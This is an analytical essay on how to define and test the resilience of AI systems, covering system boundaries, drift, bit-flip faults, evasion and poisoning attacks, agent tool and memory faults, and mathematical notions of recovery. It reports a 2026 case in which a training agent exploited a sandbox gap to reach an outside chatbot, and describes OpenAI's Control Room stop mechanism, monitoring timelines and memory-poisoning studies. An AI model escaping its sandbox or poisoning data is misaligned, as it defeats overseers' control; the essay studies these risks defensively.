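An agent built on a language model has many more state variables, including what has already happened in the session, its stored notes, its permissions and any unfinished work, such as a file it has moved but not yet renamed. Two copies with the same weights can respond differently to the same request because their sessions have different histories. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. After OpenAI trained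 for that ability, the model stayed within its instructions for longer. OpenAI also built a monitor that reviews the whole session instead of one action at a time, which makes sense if the trouble lies in the accumulated history.

| System | What changes within seconds | What changes over days or weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Nothing in the model itself; the queue of waiting requests, if that is inside the boundary | Nothing, until someone replaces the model |
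| Retrained model | The queue of waiting requests | Dataset, labels, parameters, training settings, saved copies |
| Language-model agent with memory and tools | Session history, results from tools, unfinished actions, which tools are responding | Weights of the underlying model, standing instructions, permissions, tool versions, the stock of long-term notes |

The columns describe ordinary operation, but a fault can change anything in an instant. Long-term memory does not fit the columns well because an agent can write a false note in a second and act on it for months.

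The timescales matter because a recovery deadline limits which parts can help. If an agent must be working again within a minute, it can retry a tool or start a new session, but there isn't time to retrain its model. Starting a new session clears the history but not the stored notes or the weights, so it won't fix a fault in either of those.

People have a state too, and it can change more slowly than anything in the table. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) gives the example of COBOL, an old programming language on which many American government systems still depend. Introductory courses had largely dropped it, and fewer and fewer people knew it. When unemployment claims surged at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep the benefits systems running. For decades, those systems had been losing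 the people who could repair them, and records of their daily performance would not have shown this.

### The same network with and without its surroundings

If the boundary contains only a frozen network, the system's only working part is H, which maps parameters and an input to an answer. Nothing in the system produces new parameters, so if a fault corrupts the weights, they stay corrupted whatever inputs arrive afterwards. No experiment is needed to establish this. The network may still answer correctly despite the damage, but it can't repair the weights.

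If the system also includes a program that checks the network's answers against known cases, a saved copy of the weights, and an engineer who is allowed to load it, the system can return to the original θ. If the check runs hourly and loading takes ten minutes, it can recover from this fault in little more than an hour. The network is the same in both descriptions, so two people could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether "the AI" is resilient if they draw the system's boundary differently.

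A system that learns can still have this problem, because the algorithm that produces its new parameters can only work with the data it gets. Suppose the toy classifier retrains every night on its original six X-rays. After the new scanner arrives, it will still select a threshold of 50 every night. Suppose instead that it collects new X-rays and uses its own answers as the labels. The urgent X-ray that now reads 40 enters the dataset as routine. A threshold of 50 fits those labels perfectly, so the model keeps missing the same kind of patient despite a perfect training score.

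If a model that reads medical images becomes less accurate when a hospital changes scanners, its recovery depends on radiologists to label images from the new scanner, software to deliver them, computing power for the training and usually someone to approve the result. Each of these is another system that can fail, and may fail at the same time as the model. For example, an AI tool that looks for intruders on a computer network learns from the network's logs and its analysts' judgments, and an intruder can tamper with the logs while the analysts are busy with the attack. A component's ability to learn is therefore not enough to make the whole system resilient. Engineers also have to state what the learning depends on and turn each dependency into a requirement they can test, such as that analysts will label 200 new alerts within two days of a request.

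Some methods adapt without labels. The classifier could detect that its average reading had dropped from 50 to 30 and add 20 to every reading, which would cancel the effect of the scanner. But the average would also drop in a quiet week when nobody was seriously ill. If that week's readings were 20, 30 and 40, the same correction would raise them to 40, 50 and 60, and the classifier would flag two healthy people. The readings alone aren't enough to tell whether the scanner or the patients have changed, so the knowledge that a new scanner arrived has to come from outside the model.

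OpenAI's long-running model is a similar case. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the company's existing evaluations hadn't captured. Staff paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, changed how they trained and monitored the model, and then restored limited access. This counts as recovery only if the system is defined to include the staff who made these changes.

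### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

In September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training found a gap in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and used the gap to query an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff were unsure whether it was supposed to stop, and someone shut it down manually two and a half hours later.

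In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to the company's *Control Room*. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that the service gives every research job an identifier. The job sends this identifier with each request for model output to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks whether the job still has permission and, if someone has stopped the job, returns no output. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because engines briefly store recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers write the code for individual jobs in many different ways and change it often. As NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* points out, the stop doesn't depend on the job's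 own code responding to a command.

The 35 seconds, measured from when the order arrives, apply to a system made up of the job, the engine and Control Room. The time is longer if we include the monitors and the people who decide. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI set targets of an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and a pause if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That allows about an hour, although in serious cases the monitoring system can now order a stop by itself. In September the wider system took more than two and a half hours. A faster switch would have saved very little of that time, because for most of it people didn't know whether to use one.

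Whether a system is resilient depends on the function being assessed as well as the boundary. If Control Room breaks down, the engines refuse all requests until it is working again, which engineers call failing closed. This is an excellent design for the function "no model runs without permission", but it makes Control Room a single point of failure for the function "research jobs keep making progress". After a job is stopped, recovery still requires the job to resume or a safe replacement to start.

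The system boundary can move even within one company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes relying mostly on sandboxes and monitoring while a model is in training, then increasingly on the model's own alignment and on system-level controls as it gains wider access. The company assesses at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient. Evidence about a model inside a sealed research cluster would be of little use for judging the same model on a customer's laptop, even if the weights had not changed.

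### When the AI is only one part of a service

A water company's customers want water and don't care how well its AI works. For them, the system is the whole utility, and the AI is a part that will sometimes fail. The utility must keep the water flowing when the AI fails. Pendleton and colleagues compare a bank, where a model's failure may cause an unnecessary fraud alert, with an electric or water utility, where the failure of an AI-enabled control system could cut off power or water.

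They also point out that AI and its supporting infrastructure depend on each other. AI increasingly helps to manage the electricity grid, and the data centres that run AI need electricity, water and telecommunications. A description that includes the grid in the system but leaves out the AI's power supply would hide this mutual dependence. A plan for restarting the grid after a blackout would fail if it relied on an AI service that had itself lost power. The internet company Kakao had a similar problem after a fire at a South Korean data centre in 2022. A consultant quoted in Khaleej Times' *Asia’s AI ambitions face growing risks* (2026) recalls that the loss of power disabled the monitoring tools, and that the information needed to restore the systems was concentrated at the burned site. He warns that a second supplier offers little protection if it shares the first one's network or recovery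 tools.

Some dependencies are wholly outside the operator's control. In *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, Lee imagines a customer abroad who is checking a suspicious transaction with a bank's AI assistant. The assistant stops working because the model behind it is no longer available, even though the bank's own software could be working perfectly. Lee was responding to a real event, in which Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models after a directive from the US government.

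The usual plan for when an AI system fails is that people take over. Mail & Guardian's *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* (2026), an opinion piece, distinguishes human override, which means that someone can switch the AI off, from operational fallback, which means that the work then continues. If operators no longer practise the task, or the other sources of information have gone, switching off the AI just removes something they had come to depend on. The toy hospital could go back to reading X-rays in order of arrival only because it still employed enough radiologists. RAND notes that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that we should stop training radiologists. RAND proposes a reserve of critical workers who recertify periodically and take part in drills, and accepts that such a reserve will look unproductive until it is needed.

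*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) treats the resilience of embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through machines, as a property of the arrangement around it. It argues that systems designed for statistically familiar uncertainty struggle with crises and cascading failures, and that resilience depends on limiting what the AI may do alone. It proposes four modes of human oversight and matches them to sectors by the complexity of the task, its risk and the severity of the consequences. The principle seems right, but applying it requires knowing where AI is being used. RAND's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* reports limited visibility of where and how operators are using AI, and no widely adopted method for assessing its effect on their resilience.

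### How far out to draw the line

If including engineers and backups in the system can make a fragile network count as resilient, a supplier could make any product count as resilient by widening the system's boundary far enough. For example, if the system included the whole software industry, somebody in it would eventually write a replacement for a failed product.

Part of the remedy is to count only resources that are already committed. An existing backup and an on-call engineer belong inside the boundary, but a contractor the company could probably find does not. Anything the supplier adds to the system can also fail, so the disturbances the system has to cope with then include a corrupted backup and the engineer's holiday. A supplier who wants credit for the engineer must therefore accept a test in which she is away.

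The claim should list everything outside the boundary as an assumption. In the hospital, the inside might consist of the model, the software that feeds it images, the last three saved versions, two named engineers with a deputy, and enough radiologists' time to label 500 scans. The outside would include the electricity supply, the hospital's network and the scanner's manufacturer, and the claim would not apply if any of those failed. The list should also be dated, because the system can change. Cody expects the boundary between a very capable AI and the systems around it to dissolve as they influence each other, but the description of a much simpler model can also become outdated. If the radiologists start to skip scans that the model marks as routine, they have changed the system without changing the software.

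## Specifying the disturbances

*From Metaphor to Measurement: Resilience of What to What?* (Carpenter et al., 2001) addressed vague claims about resilience in ecology by specifying what is resilient and to what. For an AI system, the boundary and the function define what is resilient. The disturbances it is resilient to must form a class, described precisely enough that two people would agree on whether a given event belongs to it.

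### Where a disturbance acts

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, disrupt the messages that AI agents send each other. They write each fault as an operator, a rule that takes a message m and the system's state S and returns altered versions of them:

φ(m, S) → (m′, S′)

In the fault-free runs, messages pass through the same software as in the runs with faults, but the operator leaves them unchanged, so the software can't explain a difference in results between the two. If m stands for any input, the notation also covers disturbances to the inputs and stored state of other AI systems, but a disturbance can also act elsewhere.

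| Where it acts | What changes | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | x, the X-ray the model receives | Dust on the detector blurs an image |
| Stored state | θ, or anything else the system keeps | A memory fault alters the threshold |
| Learning process | The dataset d or the algorithm A | Someone mislabels the training X-rays |
| Environment | Which inputs are common, or which answers are correct | A flu epidemic begins |
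| Requirements | The function or the level required | The hospital raises its target from 90 to 95 |

The last row is unusual because the target changes while the model and the patients stay the same. A model that catches 94 of every 100 urgent cases starts failing when the target rises above 94. Laprie included such functional changes in his definition of resilience. Anyone claiming resilience should specify whether the claim covers them, because a plot of performance alone would not show them.

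Moskalenko and colleagues classify disturbances by origin, as drift, faults or adversarial attacks. Disturbances with the same origin can act in different places, so a specification needs to state both the origin and where the disturbance acts.

### Drift

Drift is a change in the data a model encounters after training. X denotes the inputs, y the correct answer, and P₁ and P₂ the probabilities before and after the change. P(y | X) is the probability of an answer given the input.

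- Concept drift: P₁(y | X) ≠ P₂(y | X).
- Covariate shift: P₁(X) ≠ P₂(X), while P₁(y | X) = P₂(y | X).
- Prior shift: P₁(y) ≠ P₂(y), while P₁(X | y) = P₂(X | y).

The toy classifier flags an X-ray when its reading is at least 50, and the new scanner lowered every reading by 20. A reading of 40 used to mean a routine case and now means an urgent one. This is concept drift even though lungs and disease have not changed, because X stands for what the model receives. P(X) changed too, since readings are lower overall. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) calls this combination mixed drift. Its example is credit card fraud, with customers' holiday spending as the concept drift and fraudsters' new tactics as the covariate shift. Either label could easily fit either change, since both changes can affect which transactions are common and what a given transaction indicates.

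As an example of covariate shift, suppose a chest clinic starts to refer patients to the hospital, and their readings are from 45 to 49, a range missing from the six training X-rays. If such readings have always been urgent, P(y | X) has not changed, but the model misses all of these patients. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) describes this kind of drift as leaving the decision boundary valid. This is true of the correct boundary, but not of a learned boundary that was placed arbitrarily within a gap in the training data.

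Prior shift changes how common each answer is. Suppose the hospital's full-size model catches 95% of urgent cases and wrongly flags 10% of routine ones. In an ordinary week, 100 of 1,000 patients are urgent, so it flags 95 urgent cases and 90 routine ones, and 51% of its flags are right. In a flu week with 300 urgent patients, it flags 285 urgent cases and 70 routine ones, and 80% of its flags are right, although the model has not improved. As *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* points out, accuracy and precision depend on the balance of classes, so drift detectors that monitor them can raise an alarm when only the balance has changed. The hospital's measure, the share of urgent cases caught, stays at 95% in both weeks. By that measure the epidemic did not disturb the model, but it may well disrupt the radiologists' work, because the model flags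 355 X-rays instead of 185.

Drift also differs in timing. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, give formulas for several forms. Let D₀ be the old distribution of inputs and answers, and D₁ the new one. In sudden drift, every item before some time t comes from D₀ and every later item from D₁. In gradual drift, which lasts from t₁ to t₂, items come from both, and the old distribution appears less and less often. If the change is even, item j comes from D₁ with probability

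αⱼ = (j − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁).

They distinguish gradual drift from incremental drift, which passes through intermediate stages, and write the distribution for incremental drift as (1 − αⱼ)D₀ + αⱼD₁. But drawing each item from D₁ with probability αⱼ and otherwise from D₀ gives the same distribution, so the two formulas are equivalent. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) separates the two better. In gradual drift, two data-generating processes coexist, while in incremental drift a single process changes smoothly. A hospital that replaces its ten scanners one at a time has gradual drift, and could use a different threshold for each type of scanner. A hospital whose only scanner loses a point of brightness every week has incremental drift, and needs one threshold that keeps changing.

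In recurring drift, an old distribution returns, as when flu comes back each winter. Engineers can then reload the model that worked last time. Retraining may be useless, because if the season lasts six weeks and retraining takes eight, the new model won't be ready until the season is over.

### Faults

A fault is a cause of trouble inside the system, such as a memory bit that flips from 0 to 1. An error is the resulting difference between an element's actual state and its expected state, such as a wrong weight. A failure occurs when the system stops doing its job. Some faults produce no error, and Moskalenko and colleagues call these sleeping faults. Errors don't always lead to failures either.

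The effect of flipping one bit in a weight depends on which bit it is. Computers commonly store a weight in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale, and 23 for the fraction. Suppose the toy model multiplies each reading by a weight of 0.5 and flags results of 25 or more, the same as its usual threshold of 50 on the reading itself. An urgent patient with a reading of 60 scores 30 and is flagged.

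| Bit that flips | New weight | The patient's score | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last bit of the fraction | 0.50000006 | 30.000004 | The model still flags her |
| Sign | −0.5 | −30 | The model misses her |
| First bit of the exponent | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ | Too large to store; treated as infinite | The model flags her, and everyone else with a reading above zero |

The first flip causes an error but no failure, and the second causes both. The third makes the model flag almost everyone, so it is useless for deciding whose X-ray to read first, but it still gets a perfect score if the hospital measures only the share of urgent cases caught. Whether an error becomes a failure depends on the performance function, and the hospital's should also count false alarms.

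Hardware faults can be permanent, like a memory line stuck at 0, or transient. If a transient fault flips a bit in a stored weight, the weight stays wrong until someone reloads it. If the memory line is stuck, the reloaded copy may be wrong too. The specification therefore needs separate entries for how long a fault lasts and how long its effects last. Moskalenko and colleagues also include design faults, faults from a system's interaction with its surroundings, and software that degrades as it runs.

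### Attacks

In an evasion attack, an attacker adds an alteration ε to an input x so that the model gives a wrong answer, while the parameters θ stay the same. The output changes, H(θ, x + ε) ≠ H(θ, x), even though the correct answer has not. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. Once the attacker stops, a model that doesn't learn from its inputs needs no repair.

Poisoning acts on the learning process. The attacker corrupts the data or the training procedure, so A produces bad parameters, which affect the system's outputs even on later inputs that nobody has tampered with. To recover, engineers usually have to find the corruption, remove it and retrain, or restore parameters from before the attack.

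Moskalenko and colleagues also list attacks that query a model to copy it or learn about its training data. These attacks don't lower the model's performance, so they count as disturbances only if keeping this information confidential is part of the system's function.

Attacks and faults overlap, because people can flip bits on purpose, but an attacker can choose which bits to flip. Ten chosen flips may ruin a large network that ten random flips might not affect. A claim about accidents can reasonably rest on averages, but a claim about attacks has to hold in the worst case, within stated limits on what the attacker knows and can access.

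### What agents add

An agent calls software tools, keeps notes, runs on a model that someone else may replace, and often works with other agents. Any of these can go wrong even when the agent's own code and weights are intact.

To build a realistic mix of tool failures for *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) collected 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from public projects that connect tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. They used a language model to classify them, and about 14,800 described failures. Of these faults, 91.3% were permanent, meaning they recurred until someone fixed them, and 71.2% produced an explicit error message. Another 19.1% returned faulty content without an error message, and the rest were delays or calls that never returned. These are shares of reported problems,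 not failure rates, and people are more likely to report a fault they can reproduce, so Iannillo and colleagues treat the mix as a stress profile. Under this mix, the agents' average score for completing tasks fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

Whether a fault produces an explicit error matters a great deal. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), agents treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when it was an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it was a plausible wrong value. Even the 58.8% overstates how often they noticed the wrong value, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault. Other faults that produce no explicit error include a truncated tool result and a value that is a week out of date. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) notes that truncation leaves no error message for the agent to reason about, and the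 out-of-date value is one of the 12 fault types that *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) can inject.

Corrupted memory is a disturbance to an agent's stored state. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) tested five kinds of agent memory by planting malicious information in them and found all five susceptible, though the effects varied widely. Memory can also go wrong without an attacker. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that draws a mistaken rule from its experience and stores it. The rule shapes the agent's later actions, the agent records those actions, and it may draw the same mistaken rule from the records even after the original is deleted. The evidence for this cycle is an association between earlier and later rules, which is suggestive but not conclusive. It is still a reason to check the agent again some time after a repair.

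A new model version is a disturbance that often arrives as an improvement. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, study negative flips, questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that flip:

NFR = P(new version wrong | old version right)

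Suppose the old version answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 850, but 60 of the original 800 are now wrong. Accuracy has risen by five percentage points, and the negative flip rate is 60/800, or 7.5%. The update made things worse for a business that depended on those 60 answers. In one reported example, the old model named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth and its successor named the howler monkey. The operator also may not control when updates happen. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release and sometimes update hosted models without explicit notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a model whose code passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests that an unannounced change may have caused the failure. Because this is a single case, ordinary randomness in the model's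 output could also explain it.

Disturbances can also come from other agents. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) introduced mistakes into some agents' responses and found that performance fell by 5.5% in groups with a hierarchy, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other arrangements. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tested groups of seven agents in which between one and six were malicious. Classical theory guarantees agreement only if fewer than a third of the members are malicious, yet groups of language-model agents often coped with six out of seven on school mathematics problems. This result is consistent with the theory, because the guarantee covers anything a malicious member might send, while the experiment covered only the misbehaviour its designers supplied. An honest agent can also check a school mathematics answer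 for itself, but it couldn't check another agent's report of what a customer said on the phone.

### Stating the class

*MA-Mesh* (2026) writes the performance of a group of agents as P(Π, T, u), where Π is the group, T is the task and u is a disturbance from a set U. A claim of resilience has to specify U. A system is resilient to U if it meets its requirements for loss, recovery time and resources whenever a disturbance from U occurs. It is then also resilient to any subset of U, but we can't infer anything about disturbances outside U. We also can't rank the resilience of two systems tested on different sets.

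Besides the kind of disturbance and the place where it acts, the description of U needs four things.

*Size* needs a unit that suits the kind of disturbance: points of brightness, number of flipped bits, share of corrupted labels, or number of malicious agents. Testing only the largest size is unsafe, because small disturbances can be harder to handle. Korycki and Krawczyk note that drift detectors may miss small or local changes. If a scanner starts lowering every reading by 20 points, a detector may raise an alarm within a day, but a 6-point drop may go unnoticed for months.

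*Duration* is the time between a disturbance's start and end. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines each drift by these two points. If the hospital replaces its scanners over ten weeks, recovery time is measured from the first altered image, when the drop in performance may still be too small to see.

*Frequency* matters because recoveries can overlap. A system that needs seven days to recover but faces a new disturbance every five days may never work properly, even though it would recover from any single disturbance.

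The specification has to say explicitly whether disturbances can occur in *combination*, because a system that survives two disturbances separately may not survive them together. In the toy hospital, every urgent patient has a reading of at least 60, and the model flags readings of 50 or more. If the scanner takes 10 off each reading, an urgent patient at 60 now reads 50 and is still flagged. If a flipped bit instead changes the stored threshold from 50 to 58, the patient's reading of 60 is still high enough. If both happen, the patient reads 50 against a threshold of 58, and the model misses them.

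For the hospital, U might contain any change of scanner or settings that shifts readings by up to 20 points in either direction, is complete within ten weeks, and happens at most twice a year. Each change could occur alone or together with one random bit flip in the model's memory. This class would be modest and exclude deliberate attacks, but an evaluator could test it.

### Disturbances that nobody foresaw

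*Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* holds that resilience is about events that no one foresaw. If so, a closed list of disturbances seems inadequate. A network built to survive the loss of N nodes may be vulnerable when it loses more, and preparing for the worst conceivable loss would take an impractical amount of spare equipment. It makes more sense to spend some of that money on the ability to notice trouble and reorganize, which can help whatever the cause. IWMI, a research institute for water management, similarly distinguishes "specified resilience", of one function to one disturbance, from general resilience to surprises.

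The objection to an open-ended claim of resilience is that nobody can test it. No system survives everything, so the claim can mean only that the system copes with surprises in general. No test result could refute that, because the supplier can respond to any failure by saying that the surprise was too big. And once an evaluator writes a disturbance into a test, it is no longer unforeseen.

A disturbance can be unforeseen by the people who build and train a system but known to its evaluator. The evaluator can keep some kinds of disturbance secret from them, much as researchers hold back test data when they train a model. The developers might prepare for timeouts and new scanners, and only later learn that the test also included a corrupted memory. They can then make a specific claim, such as that the system recovered from eight of ten kinds of disturbance that its builders had not seen.

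The withheld kinds of disturbance must differ enough from the known ones. An agent that learned to handle timeouts will probably handle a missing tool, because both produce error messages, but Kraishan's results suggest that success with error messages is little guide to how it will handle plausible wrong values. It is better to withhold a whole family, such as every quiet fault, than a few members of each family. Withholding more kinds also supports a stronger conclusion. If a system recovers from all ten withheld kinds, and these are a random sample of the kinds it will meet, we can be 95% confident only that it would fail on no more than about 26% of kinds. With thirty out of thirty, the limit falls to about 10%.

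An evaluator can withhold only the kinds of disturbance she has thought of, and real surprises are not a random sample of those kinds or of any others. The test therefore gives evidence about how a system handles surprises, but it doesn't establish that the system is resilient to all of them. I think the reply succeeds to that extent, and that evaluators should report the score on withheld kinds alongside the named class of disturbances, not in place of it. Each withheld kind can test for surprise only once, because developers can prepare for it after they see the results.

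### Poison that looks like drift

Suppose the toy hospital retrains its model whenever newly labelled X-rays arrive. It receives six whose readings and labels exactly match what the new scanner would produce, but a saboteur could also have invented them while the old scanner was still in use. The algorithm selects a threshold of 30 either way. This repairs the model if the scanner is new, but if the old scanner is still in use, the model starts to flag healthy people with readings of 30 and 40.

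A better algorithm wouldn't help. A is a function from datasets to parameters, so identical datasets give identical parameters, and no algorithm that sees only the data can respond correctly in both cases. (A randomized algorithm could respond differently on different mornings, but only by luck.)

Real attackers may not be able to imitate a real change perfectly, but they may not need to. Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish attacks that insert separate false examples from attacks whose examples form a coherent false concept, which outlier filters miss. A false concept can make the model adapt needlessly or interfere with its adaptation to a real change. It can also take up experts' time, because its examples look new and so seem worth labelling. Existing drift detectors can't distinguish false concepts from real changes, so Korycki and Krawczyk built one meant to resist poisoning. They assume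 that false data will usually be a small and perhaps periodic part of the stream, while real drift grows. This is a reasonable assumption, but a patient attacker could make false drift grow too.

Refusing all unfamiliar data would prevent this, but it would also prevent the model from following real drift. *Online Robust and Adaptive Learning from Data Streams* (2020) describes a general trade-off in which robustness to outlying data tends to fall as a learner adapts more readily. For example, suppose a system estimates the average reading and each day moves its estimate a fraction r of the way towards that day's average. After a real drop of 20 points, a tracker with r = 0.5 is only 2.5 points off after three days, while one with r = 0.1 is still 14.6 points off. But an attacker can exploit this faster adaptation, because a single day of false data that is 20 points too low moves the fast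 tracker by 10 points and the slow one by only 2.

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out when a defence can be guaranteed to work. They consider a model that learns one task after another while an attacker who knows its current state poisons some of the data. They classify attacks by frequency, magnitude and whether they shift the data in a consistent direction or only add noise that averages out. If the attacker shifts the data in a fixed share of all tasks, the malicious shifts can become statistically indistinguishable from legitimate ones. In those cases, no method of the type they study can guarantee that the model converges on good performance, even when each attack is limited in size. If the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, however long the learning goes on, their defence guarantees convergence, even against attacks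 of unlimited size.

Their abstract's claim that "no defense succeeds" in the bad cases goes further than their theorem, which covers only methods that limit how far each update moves the model. A missing guarantee also doesn't mean that every attack works. The encouraging result is about convergence in the long run, which doesn't rule out serious harm along the way. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, showed that an attacker who could reach only one task and knew nothing about the model could still badly disrupt what the model remembered and what it learned next.

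Privacy can make the problem worse. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model and send updates to a server instead of their data. *Trustworthy Edge AI* explains that the server can't easily tell whether an unusual update comes from unusual but honest data or from manipulation, and that encrypting individual updates makes them even harder to inspect.

A claim of resilience to drift should therefore also state whether U includes data that imitate drift. If it does, the system needs evidence that the attacker can't forge along with the data. The hospital could check whether anyone installed a scanner, or scan a test object with a known reading of 60. If the machine still reports 60, the new labels are wrong, however consistent they look. The time these checks take counts toward the recovery time. If the hospital allows seven days and spends two confirming that the drift is real,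 it has five left to retrain the model.

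## Defining functional states and recovery

Suppose the hospital's engineers spend their five days retraining the triage model. On the last day, its weights have changed and it catches 94 of every 100 urgent cases instead of 95. Under some mathematical definitions, the system has not recovered because it has not returned to its original state, while under others it recovered as soon as it caught 90 of every 100.

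A *functional state* describes which functions a system performs and how well. The *acceptable set* contains the functional states in which the system meets its users' requirements. *Recovery* is a return to that set within a stated time of leaving it. Most mathematical accounts of recovery began as models of lakes, fisheries and factories, so they need some adjustment to apply to systems that learn.

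### Return to an equilibrium

Dynamical systems theory describes a system by a rule for how its state x changes over time, dx/dt = f(x). An *attractor* is a state, or a repeating pattern of states, that the system approaches from anywhere nearby. Its *basin of attraction*, which Holling called a domain of attraction, is the set of starting states that lead to it.

These two ideas put numbers on Holling's two notions of resilience. Near an equilibrium, the *characteristic return time* is

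t_R = −1/λ_max,

where λ_max is the rate at which the slowest-fading deviation grows. It is negative for a stable equilibrium. (For a state with many variables, it is the largest real part of any eigenvalue of the matrix of first derivatives of f.) In the long run, a small deviation shrinks to about 37% of its size in each return time. *Basin stability* is the probability that a disturbance leaves the system somewhere inside the basin, so that it eventually comes back.

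Suppose a model retrains continuously on its own answers, and x is the share of them that are right. Above some share a, the right answers outweigh the wrong ones and training improves the model. Below a, training spreads the errors. A simple equation with this behaviour is

dx/dt = k·x·(x − a)·(1 − x),

where k sets the speed and time is in weeks. The model ends up either always right (x = 1) or always wrong (x = 0). Near x = 1, its return time is 1/(k(1 − a)). If a disturbance is equally likely to leave x anywhere between 0 and 1, its basin stability is 1 − a.

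| | k | a | Return time near x = 1 | Basin stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model | 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 weeks | 0.2 |
| Slow model | 1 | 0.2 | 1.25 weeks | 0.8 |

The fast model recovers from small disturbances in less than half the time, but it never recovers from four out of five disturbances in this example. *Resilience of dynamical systems* (Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo, 2021) reviews 22 indicators of resilience and explains that return rates depend only on the system's behaviour close to the attractor, so they can't show the largest disturbance the system can absorb.

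Basin stability has the opposite weakness, because it ignores time. If the slow model starts at x = 0.21, it takes about 23 weeks to get within 0.05 of perfect. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) therefore includes *finite-time basin stability*, which counts only the starting states that get close enough to the attractor by a deadline. With a deadline of ten weeks, the slow model's score falls from 0.80 to about 0.70. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025) combines the deadline and the probability in one statement: after time τ, the system is within a distance ν of the attractor with probability at least μ.

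Averaging recovery times can mislead. Morr and colleagues modelled the Atlantic circulation that carries warm water north, and added fresh water until the present circulation could no longer persist. The median recovery time rose as the collapse approached, then fell steeply just before it. They suggest that the basin, the set of starting points from which the circulation recovers, had shrunk and lost the points that recovered slowly, so the median included only quick recoveries. An AI team would similarly understate its repair time if it averaged only the incidents it had managed to repair.

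When disturbances are frequent, each one can hit before the system has fully recovered from the last. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology* (2015) points out that the speed of return then matters throughout the basin. The slow model gains at most about 0.105 a week, when x is about 0.71. If disturbances lower its score by 0.15 every week, the score will eventually fall below the threshold of 0.2, even though the model could easily recover from any one of those losses if it started at x = 1.

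All these measures assume an attractor, a fixed rule of change and a sensible way to measure distance between states. A frozen network has no attractor among its weights. Nothing moves them, so every set of weights is an equilibrium, and the return time after a memory fault is infinite even if the fault changes none of the network's answers. Return rate can also mislead under drift. If a system quickly restored the toy classifier's old threshold after the scanner changed, it would have an excellent return rate but miss patients. Morr and colleagues sampled 100,000 starting states for each setting of models with two or three variables, and they expect the computation needed to rise drastically with more variables. A large language model has billions of weights. The formulas work better if x stands for performance, as it did in the self-training example.

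### Steering the system back

People usually repair AI systems, so control theory, the mathematics of steering a system despite outside disturbances, fits them better than the model of a ball rolling downhill. *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience* (De Lara, 2017) describes a system by its state x, the controls u available to a decision-maker, and an uncertain course of events ω. A *strategy* is a rule for choosing a control at each moment based on the information available by then. A *recovery regime* is a set of acceptable histories of the states and controls together.

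Let Λ(x) be the set of strategies that, starting from state x, produce a history in the recovery regime. The set of resilient states is then

X_R = {x : Λ(x) is not empty}.

A state is resilient if at least one strategy works. For the hospital, the controls might include retraining, reloading a saved model, and going back to reading X-rays in order of arrival. The uncertain events include scanner changes, whose timing and size are unknown.

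De Lara's framework generalizes viability theory, which studies whether a system can keep within given limits. If A is a set of acceptable states, the recovery time for a course of events ω is

τ(ω) = the earliest time r such that x(s) is in A at every time s ≥ r.

A strategy counts as resilient if it achieves this for every shock in a chosen set. A probabilistic version asks only that the system respect its limits from some time onwards with probability at least β. (The simplest viability formula in the paper requires the state to be in A from the start, although the accompanying text describes a strategy that drives it *towards* A. The version with τ is the one that allows a system to leave and return.)

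A recovery regime can also include conditions on a whole history, such as "the figure falls below 90 no more than twice". The state at a single moment is enough to check such a condition only if it includes a count of past failures.
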